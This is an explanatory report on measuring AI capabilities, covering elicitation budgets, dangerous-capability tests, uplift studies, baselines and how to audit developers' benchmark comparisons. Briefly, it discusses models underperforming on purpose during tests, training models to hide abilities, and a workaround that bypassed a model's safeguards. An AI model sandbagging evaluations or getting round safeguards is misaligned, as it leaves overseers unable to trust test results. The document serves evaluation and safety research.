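1. Run a pilot with the newest model, since newer models tend to level off last. Include the longest tasks and set a generous limit.
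2. Record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs produces the whole curve. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false if it knows its budget.
3. If any attempt succeeded in the second half of the budget, double the budget and run the pilot again.
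4. Read how the failed attempts ended. If many ran out of tokens, the budget is too small. If most ended with the model repeating itself, more tokens probably won't help, but a different harness might. Check too that a turn or time limit didn't stop the model first.
5. Use the resulting budget for every model. If the money runs out before the curve levels off, describe the score as a lower bound and give the gain from the last doubling.

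The third step is too strict for a full-sized test, where one late success among hundreds of attempts means little. McFadyen and colleagues instead calculate

slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap / 2)] / log₁₀(2)

and treat the curve as flat if the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase. This tolerates a rise of up to 0.3 points in the last doubling, or one extra success in 500 attempts, which a small pilot can't measure.

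AISI and Irregular suggest another way to choose a budget, which is to find where the cost per success is lowest. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on a set of tasks and calculates the results at three spending limits:

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $98 | 5 | $19.60 |
| $5 | $400 | 40 | $10.00 |
| $20 | $1,220 | 50 | $24.40 |

Of the three limits, $5 is the best value. Most attempts stop before they can succeed at $1, and much of the money at $20 goes on attempts that would fail anyway. A company that will pay for the model's work should probably compare rival models near the $5 limit. But the score of 40% understates what the model can do. The last ten successes cost $82 each, and a tester who wants to measure the most it can do has to pay for them.

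## Comparisons and effort in dangerous-capability evaluations

Testers looking for dangerous abilities need to find out what a determined person could get a model to do. A company buying a model can ignore successes that cost $82 each, but testers can't assume that an attacker would ignore them.

### What a failed attempt shows

A model that breaks into a simulated network once has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with those tools, that budget and that number of tries. In the earlier algebra, let c be the score that the attacker the testers are worried about could reach with the model. If the testers put in less effort than that attacker would, they measure c − L, so apart from luck their result is a lower bound on c.

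Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't complete a task. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the April 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten independent attempts 35% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%.

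Testers can treat a model's failure as evidence of inability only if they show that they searched for the ability at least as hard as the people they fear would, and that their procedure would probably have found it if it existed. They can also leave a safety margin. A METR (2025) framework document tied to the EU's rules asks for both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". For example, if extra safeguards apply at a score of 60 and the testers think they may have missed 15 points, they should apply the safeguards at 45. They should base the margin on evidence, such as how much the last few rounds of elicitation raised the score.

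### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the assumptions testers must make to treat a test result as an upper bound on risk. Testers first choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a similar but safer task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the real setting. Even with excellent elicitation, the bound isn't valid if the safer task leaves out what makes the real one possible.

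Elicitation has to cover both what people could make the model do and what the model might do in real use but didn't do in testing. Testers cover the first with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. Redwood Research argues that a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the terrorists likely to act alone and is probably more skilled. The open-source community is more capable than the red team, but the red team can use the same published techniques as a lone attacker.

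That argument holds only on the date of the test, because techniques improve. A developer can test again later, and can add safeguards if it has kept the model on its own servers, but it can't withdraw the model once it has released the weights.

For the model's own behaviour, Redwood Research compares prompting a "helpful-only" model with fine-tuning the model on the dangerous ability itself or on a safe substitute for it. A helpful-only model is trained to follow requests without refusing harmful ones.

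| | Prompting a helpful-only model | Fine-tuning for the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | One model serves for many tests | Training can correct problems specific to the task |
| What testers assume | They have listed the ways the model might underperform, helpfulness training removes most of them, and the rest are unlikely | A weakness on the test tasks also appears on the training tasks, lowers the training score, and disappears with training |
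| How it can fail | The model still avoids some harmful tasks, or answers as a typical person would | There are too few examples, or the examples show a poor method |

Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. If the developer includes a few dangerous tasks in helpfulness training, the model will probably lose any general reluctance to help with harm. A habit of imitating people may survive that training because it causes no trouble on most requests. A model could also underperform on purpose. In that case, Redwood Research would want fine-tuning and evidence that it removes the problem.

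Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can make a capable model worse. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training those agents to work like people might take away a method that suits them. Trial-and-error training avoids this, but it may never find the best method.

Fine-tuning can also overstate the original model's ability by teaching it something new. This matters if attackers can use the model only through a chat window. If they can download the weights, they can do the same training, so the newly taught ability counts. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Neither method gives an upper bound on the model's ability without evidence about the particular model and task.

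### Effort matched to the people feared

A red team can be less capable than one potential attacker and far more capable than another, so testers need to decide which attackers they are worried about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes two groups for chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, the group is people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. A test in which novices type questions into a chatbot is relevant to the first group but provides little evidence about the second.

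An attacker's budget limits how many times they can try. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models that anyone can download. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore buy 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro.

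Suppose a cheap model succeeds on average once in 200 independent attempts. Testers who run it ten times have a 5% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who runs it 840 times has a 98% chance of getting one. Repeated attempts are riskier in a real attack, because a failed one may alert the target. But ten attempts may still be too few to test a model this cheap.

Time and access matter too. Testers may have a few weeks before release, while attackers have as long as the model remains available. With the weights, they can also remove the model's training to refuse and fine-tune it for their purpose. A reasonable minimum for each threat might look like this:

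| People feared | Their access | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| A science graduate with a few hundred dollars | A public chatbot | People of similar skill, with enough time to learn how to use the model well |
| A funded team of specialists | Paid access, possibly stolen weights | Specialists with custom tools, many attempts and a version that doesn't refuse |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Full control | The same specialist work plus fine-tuning, repeated as techniques improve |

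Testers should measure ability and safeguards separately. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that attempt, but not that the model lacks the ability. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI retried them instead of recording the model as unable to do them.

### Checking the procedure on a reference model

Testers also need evidence that their procedure can detect the ability. They can get it by running the procedure on a reference model, which is already known to have that ability. If the procedure finds the ability in a fraction q of attempts, then

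chance that an equally responsive capable model fails n times = (1 − q)ⁿ

| Success rate on the reference model | Chance of 20 failures in a row | Failures needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | Less than one in a billion | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 149 |

Suppose testers thought beforehand that a new model had a 50% chance of having the ability, and that a model without it never passes. After 20 failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 11% if q is 1 in 10, but only to 40% if q is 1 in 50. Without the reference model, testers could not tell how strong the 20 failures were as evidence that the new model lacks the ability.

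The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Testers know q. An estimate from ten tries is very uncertain. Suppose the reference model succeeded once in ten tries and the new model failed 20 times. If both models had the same success rate, the only success in the 30 runs would still fall among the reference model's ten runs one time in three. This is weak evidence that the models differ.
- The attempts are independent. If a broken tool stops every run, 20 failures are no more informative than one.
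- The new model, if capable, responds to the procedure as well as the reference model does. This is doubtful if testers spent weeks adapting their prompts to the reference model.
- The tasks and budgets are the same for both models.

Shared bugs and poorly fitting prompts make a long run of failures more likely, so the true chance is probably higher than the value in the table.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of a security company, extends the calculation to cases where a model without the dangerous ability sometimes passes. If capable models pass at rate q₁ and others at rate q₀, then n failures multiply the odds that the model is capable by

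[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on models that have an ability and 10% of the time on models that lack it. One failure then divides the odds that the tested model has the ability by nine. If the second rate were 85%, five failures would divide the odds by less than eight. A high success rate on the reference model is therefore not enough, and testers should also run the procedure on a model they are confident lacks the ability.

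Kaur shows that adding more ordinary prompts is an inefficient way to test for rare harms. A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 prompts is almost as likely to give none in a set of 520 as a model that does so for one in 2,000. The money is usually better spent on improving the procedure's ability to distinguish between the two cases.

The best reference model is one that can only just do the task. In earlier tests, two of the strongest models completed the simulation The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. When AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model that succeeds 7 times in 10 is a good check that the simulation works, but Kimi K3 is a better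 check on whether the procedure can detect a model that is barely capable of the task, though testers should first run it more than ten times.

When no model has yet shown an ability, evaluators have no reference model to compare against. Redwood Research recommends that developers train a model to hide a known ability and check whether their elicitation procedure recovers it. But this tests recovery only up to a level of ability that researchers have already seen, and a model trained to hide an ability may differ from one whose ability is naturally hard to elicit.

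### What the EU and developers' frameworks require

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its appendix on elicitation, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its compute budget, tools, harness and prompts.

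This is the right standard, but it leaves much to judgement. "State of the art" changes as researchers publish new methods, and developers could reasonably disagree about which attackers to match. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

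Developers also publish their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Results on the criteria closest to elicitation varied much more:

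| What the framework should explain | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Why its elicitation methods are thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five developers at 0% |
| How often it will repeat tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven developers at 10% or below |
| How it will account for later improvements, such as new tools or fine-tuning | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven developers at 10% or below |

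The last row is the most worrying because a developer may test thoroughly before release and still underestimate what people will do with the model a year later. Stelling and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or below on tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

These scores rate written commitments. A developer may run excellent tests despite a vague framework, or fail to follow a detailed one. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, and in the July version the company acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its earlier score of 75% for elicitation therefore can't be assumed to apply to the new policy.

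### The baseline in an uplift study

Even a well-elicited score doesn't show how much a model adds to what people could already do. Uplift studies measure this directly by giving one group the model, giving a control group only existing tools, and comparing how well the two groups do on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

Suppose 50% of people complete a task with a new model, 20% with only internet search, and 8% with no tools. The model's uplift is 30 percentage points over search and 42 over no tools. The larger figure exaggerates the danger because nearly everyone already has a search engine.

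A control group can also underperform. If poor motivation lowers its success rate from 20% to 12%, the uplift rises from 30 points to 38 without any change in the model. Both groups should therefore get the same pay, time and training. Testers also need to check which tools people used. If members of the control group secretly ask a chatbot for help, or their search engine displays AI-written answers, the study will understate the uplift over search without AI.

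The group with the model can underperform too, because participants who have used it for an afternoon may get less from it than an attacker who practises for months. A small uplift in such a study is therefore a lower bound, as is a low score in a test without people.

Most studies are also small enough for chance to matter. With 50 people in each group, the 30-point uplift has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. If the control group used the developer's previous model and 44% succeeded, the uplift would be 6 points with a margin of about 20, which is compatible with either no uplift or a large one. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 760 people per group.

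Developers then have to decide what to do with an inconclusive result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such caution is sensible when a mistake could kill many people.

### How small steps add up

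The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a company adds safeguards only when a new model raises people's success rate by at least 10 points over its latest released model:

| What people have | Success rate | Gain over the latest release | Gain over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 20% | | |
| Model 1 | 26% | 6 points | 6 points |
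| Model 2 | 32% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Model 3 | 38% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Model 4 | 44% | 6 points | 24 points |
| Model 5 | 50% | 6 points | 30 points |

The success rate rises from 20% to 50% without any release triggering the rule. The second model would have triggered it if the baseline had been fixed at search alone.

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline when assessing whether a model could help create new chemical and biological weapons. Under its policy, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do something that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. Fixing the baseline prevents each new release from raising it for the next, but testers may find it harder to recruit people who will work with old tools and to keep those tools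 running.

Comparison with competitors can produce the same gradual increase in risk across an industry. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks that let the companies take competitors' safeguards into account. If another company had already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its model would add little risk. Each release can add little risk while the total keeps growing.

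Still, freely available models are the right baseline for some decisions. Protecting a model's weights from thieves achieves little if they can download a better model. The framework in METR (2025) therefore applies certain security requirements only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. A developer should compare its model with freely available ones to decide whether a particular safeguard would help, and with a fixed baseline to measure how much risk has built up.

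A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed baseline. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) recounts that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a workaround that bypassed the safeguards by asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without the workaround. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards.

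Anthropic later proposed a severity scale that would give a workaround a score of zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. Without these conditions, a developer could dismiss a finding by showing that an expert can get the same result from an older model after a month of work.

### Kimi K3 compared with open and closed models

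In their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared the model with the strongest US models, whose developers keep the weights private, and with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability as of June. Moonshot AI planned to release K3's weights later in July.

On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the strongest US models step 28.5.

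Refusals don't explain the gap, because the US models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore support placing K3 well below the US frontier and above GLM-5.2 on these tests.

These results are weaker evidence about how much K3 could do. Its hosting arrangements limited testers to a selection of tests, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. A model with a 7% chance of solving each of 41 tasks would fail all of them about one time in 20 if it had one attempt at each. The actual tasks vary in difficulty, so K3 might do better on the easiest ones with more attempts.

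The average on The Last Ones also doesn't show the most important run, in which K3 completed all 32 steps. Its other nine attempts must have reached about step 15 on average. An attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about the complete run than the average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the complete run that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

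The relevant comparison depends on the decision. The gap to the US models matters to someone estimating how far Chinese developers trail American ones. GLM-5.2 is the better baseline for judging what releasing K3's weights would add, because people could already download it.

AISI's separate study of open-weight models, which did not include K3, shows how under-elicitation can distort such a gap. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did no elicitation specific to them, which would leave defenders less time than estimated.

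The token budget probably does not explain the result, at least on short tasks. The open models matched the same closed models whether AISI allowed 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per task. Neither test measures how much a custom harness or fine-tuning would improve performance, and people who download a model can try both.

### Claude Mythos Preview and two kinds of hacking ability

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also described the model as a step up from earlier ones. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

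Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found that some of the disagreement arose because evaluators had different versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known flaws. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The comparison supports a real jump in exploit development, though its size is uncertain. Many scores came from the developers' own reports, and the elicitation effort behind them may have differed.

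The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a large rise in spending. Anthropic's programme for securing important software offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

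Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. First, AISLE, a startup, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a known flaw is usually easier than finding one in a large codebase, so this is weaker evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves. Second, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. This may mean that the older tools were nearly as good, or that curl had few flaws left.

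A better comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same harness, budget and unscanned code, then count the confirmed flaws each finds. Until someone publishes such a comparison, Epoch AI's narrower conclusion is reasonable. Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, and it probably helped defenders by raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. How much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget remains unclear.

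### Can strong elicitation exaggerate the risk?

The opposite worry is that evaluators who use an elaborate setup may credit a model with abilities that belong to the software around it. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program and built a harness around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters). The harness included handwritten patterns for spotting flaws, prepared exploits and a crash detector. The full system found all nine flaws. Without the handwritten parts, the model produced no confirmed crashes and correctly identified the source line of only two flaws.

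Scoring can exaggerate danger as well. In another experiment, a language model used as a grader scored Claude Sonnet 4 as complying with 40% of 225 attempts to obtain harmful help. One of the researchers read the flagged responses and found none with usable harmful content. Relying on a single reader is a weakness, but three automated graders using a stricter scoring guide also gave rates far below 40%.

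Simulated attacks can be too easy in other ways. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a path that would work. A model that completes it may still fail against a well-run company network.

These are good reasons to describe results carefully, but not to elicit less. Any harm to victims comes from the whole system, regardless of how much each part contributes. If the harness is public, or the attackers could build it, the relevant score is the one the model gets with it. If a team of specialists needed months to build the harness and keeps it private, that score is weak evidence of what a novice could do today. To measure what the model adds, testers can run the harness with a much weaker model and, where possible, with no model.

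Testers should also keep the ability score separate from their estimate of how well defences would work. If they weaken the setup to allow for alarms and defenders, nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to the model and how much to the guess about defences. It is better to report results at several levels of effort. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time for a novice with a chatbot, 30% for a specialist with custom tools and 45% after fine-tuning. A developer worried only about novices might reasonably act on the 5%, but it should repeat the novice test with the specialist's tools if they are published.

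## Reporting a comparison and checking someone else's

Scores at several levels of effort are useful only if readers can tell which level each score came from. Launch announcements often make this hard. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced major models in the first week of September 2026. All four published scores next to those of rivals, and Marie (2026) put the four tables side by side in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Someone who took the tables at face value would conclude that Meta now had the best coding model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's, with Anthropic's far behind.

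### Four scores on DeepSWE

That conclusion comes from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks made by Datacurve. On its public leaderboard, every model works in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, according to Harbor, a platform for running agent tests. Epoch AI adds that each model attempts the full set four times. The launch scores came from several sources:

| Model | Launch score | What the developers disclosed |
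|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta ran it in mini-swe-agent at maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI ran it in its research environment or through its API, and reported the best score at any effort setting |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, which listed Gemini at 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic averaged five runs at maximum effort and did not name the harness |

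Fable 5.1's last place is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic writes in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it read the failed attempts and found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions, for example because Fable 5.1 had added input checks that the task did not require. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, but OpenAI also listed Artificial Analysis's overall index in its launch table, and Fable 5.1 leads Astra there by 65.7 to 61.2.

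### Different scores for the same rival

The tables also disagree about models that none of the four companies had just released. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already on sale, and several of the companies used them as baselines:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Sol | Not listed | 65.7% | 62.7% |
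| AutomationBench (business workflows), Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

The OSWorld scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks, are fairly easy to trace. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks with later fixes and its own corrections to the setup and grading. It warned that the results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI rejected the modified version and used a run by the benchmark's authors on the tasks that work offline. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell blank, which is better than filling it with a score from a different test. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4%, which is fair only if Gemini was tested on the same modified tasks.

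The choice affects how far Meta's model trails Opus 5. Meta's model scored 66.9% in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, which is 1.4 points behind if Opus scored 68.3% and 8.5 points behind if Opus scored 75.4%.

The AutomationBench figures are harder to reconcile. Marie attributes gaps this large to the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget, scoring or a mix of these. Opus 5 and Sol both score higher in Meta's table, by 23 and 27–29 points respectively, so a different benchmark version or scoring rule seems more likely than neglect of one rival.

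A reader can still compare Muse Spark and Astra through the rivals that appear in both tables. In Meta's table, Muse trails Opus 5 by 0.7 points and leads Sol by 2.9. In OpenAI's, Astra leads Opus 5 by 14.5 points and Sol by 23.3. Astra is therefore probably the stronger of the two on this benchmark, even though it scored 41.4% in OpenAI's table and Muse scored 49.6% in Meta's. The size of Astra's lead is unknown, because a point may not mean the same thing in both tables.

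### When to reuse a published score

Copying a rival's published score can be legitimate, and Marie argues that it can be better than rerunning the rival in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its own models in Claude Code and took Sol's 37.3% from the public leaderboard, where Sol had run in OpenAI's Codex at maximum effort. Each model therefore ran in its own developer's harness. For an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes a similar policy of using rivals' self-reported scores at their highest reasoning setting where available.

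Reusing a published score is misleading when the new model gets help that the earlier model didn't have. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that edits files outside the task, even if the edit is useful. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such edits, but reported its score without that instruction, 63.6%. OpenAI listed that score beside 64.5% for Astra, which it had told to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI quoted its instruction in a footnote and said it had not optimised the instruction for the benchmark, but the instruction could still account for the whole 0.9-point lead.

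Rerunning a rival's model also has problems. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and got 58.1% for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic reports 62.1%. Astra scored 63.4%, so it leads by 5.3 points using OpenAI's figure or 1.3 using Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure is better for this comparison if OpenAI graded all the models alike and its setup suited Claude. Readers would need to see Claude's answers to check whether the setup suited it, so a developer in this position should report both figures.

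Copied figures can also go out of date within days. Marie and the software company Vellum both quoted OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row as listing 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5, which are Anthropic's own results. OpenAI's page has also listed 44.5% and 52.6% for these models, presumably after an update. Anyone who copies a score should save a dated copy of the page.

A sensible rule is for developers to reuse a rival model's score only if the benchmark version, scoring method and grader match their own, and the rival received at least as much elicitation effort as their model. They should name the source beside the reused score. If the conditions for reuse aren't met, they should rerun the rival or leave its cell in the table blank.

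### What to disclose for every model

A report should give the same details for the baselines as for the new model. The September launches show why each one matters:

| Detail | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards and test date | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and scored 55.8% and 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Benchmark version and scoring rule | Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit and 39.6% without it |
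| Prompt and solved examples | Astra had extra instructions on FrontierCode |
| Harness and tools | Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 on BenchCAD, a design test, without tools and 0.843 with them |
| Budget | Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's newest hacking test under a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| Attempts | Anthropic averaged 10 attempts per task for Fable 5.1 on a science benchmark where the public leaderboard used three |
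| Configurations tried | OpenAI reported the best score at any effort setting |
| Who ran the test | Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench in OpenAI's table and 46.7% in Meta's |
| Uncertainty | Anthropic's standard errors on the science benchmark were 3.5 to 4.5 points |
| Results and outputs for each item | Anthropic found valid DeepSWE solutions among the failures only by reading them |

Developers sometimes give models different tools, and disclosing this lets readers judge the effect. For an image test of an earlier version of Muse Spark, Meta disclosed that Muse and Gemini had a cropping tool while GPT had a Python interpreter.

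Item-level results also let readers calculate the uncertainty of a lead. The formula from the hospital example needs d, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right, and readers can't work out d from the total scores alone. Suppose two models each attempt DeepSWE's 113 tasks once and score about 75.4% and 74%. If they succeed on almost the same tasks, d could be as low as 1.4%, and the 95% margin of error is about 2 points. If their successes overlap as little as possible, d is about 51% and the margin is 13 points.

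### Reporting standards and compliance

Several groups have tried to standardise these disclosures, each for a different kind of test:

| Standard | Covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, as drafted in January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Test settings, statistical uncertainty, item-level as well as overall results, and claims no broader than the evidence |
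| VERSIO-AI v1.2 | Academic papers that test a named model on an applied task | 13 items about the model and how the authors ran it |
| Evaluation Cards | Public scores from papers, leaderboards and developers | Linked records of the benchmark, the test run and the model |
| STREAM (ChemBio) | Tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities | Among other things, details of the human baseline, or a reason for having none |

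NIST's draft voluntary guidance treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, with results reported for each task. They point out that two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do that with the second.

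Forms that people must fill in by hand have rarely caught on, so for *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that collects details from existing databases and shows readers what is missing. It also traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, so that readers don't mistake a result on one part of a maths benchmark for a result on the whole.

Evaluation results are usually poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside group supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in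 none.

Some of these gaps may exist only in the databases, since a developer can disclose a setting in a PDF without anyone entering it there. But academic papers also omit settings. Gringras and Salahshoor, who proposed VERSIO-AI, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases.

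Readers can rarely find details missing from one report in a second source. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Even if a report discloses everything about the models, readers still need to check the benchmark itself. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard needs an audit trail showing how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the organisers did about leaked answers, and how models score on any cleaner subset.

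His main example is OpenAI, which stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that advice after finding that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set were broken. It did not publish a list of the broken tasks. The top score on that set had reached 80.3%. If exactly 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

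### Auditing a comparison

A reader can check most published comparisons without running a model:

1. Find the claim. Write down what the developer says in words, and separately what the order of the table suggests.
2. Find the source of each score, including who ran the test, when, and on which version of the benchmark. Count a figure that several tables have copied as one measurement.
3. Compare effort. List the harness, reasoning setting, budget, attempts and prompt for each model, and mark whatever is unknown.
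4. Check the baseline against independent measurements, such as a public leaderboard or another team's run. If two models appear only in separate tables, compare each with a rival that appears in both.
5. Estimate how much of the gap unequal effort could explain, using known effects from similar tests, and then allow for chance.
6. Restate the claim so that it covers only the versions, setup and date that the evidence covers.

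The second step can involve several documents. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for its methods. There, according to Marie, Google attributes most rivals' scores to the rivals' own reports.

### Auditing Meta's DeepSWE row

Meta's launch table has this row for DeepSWE:

| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
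|---|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

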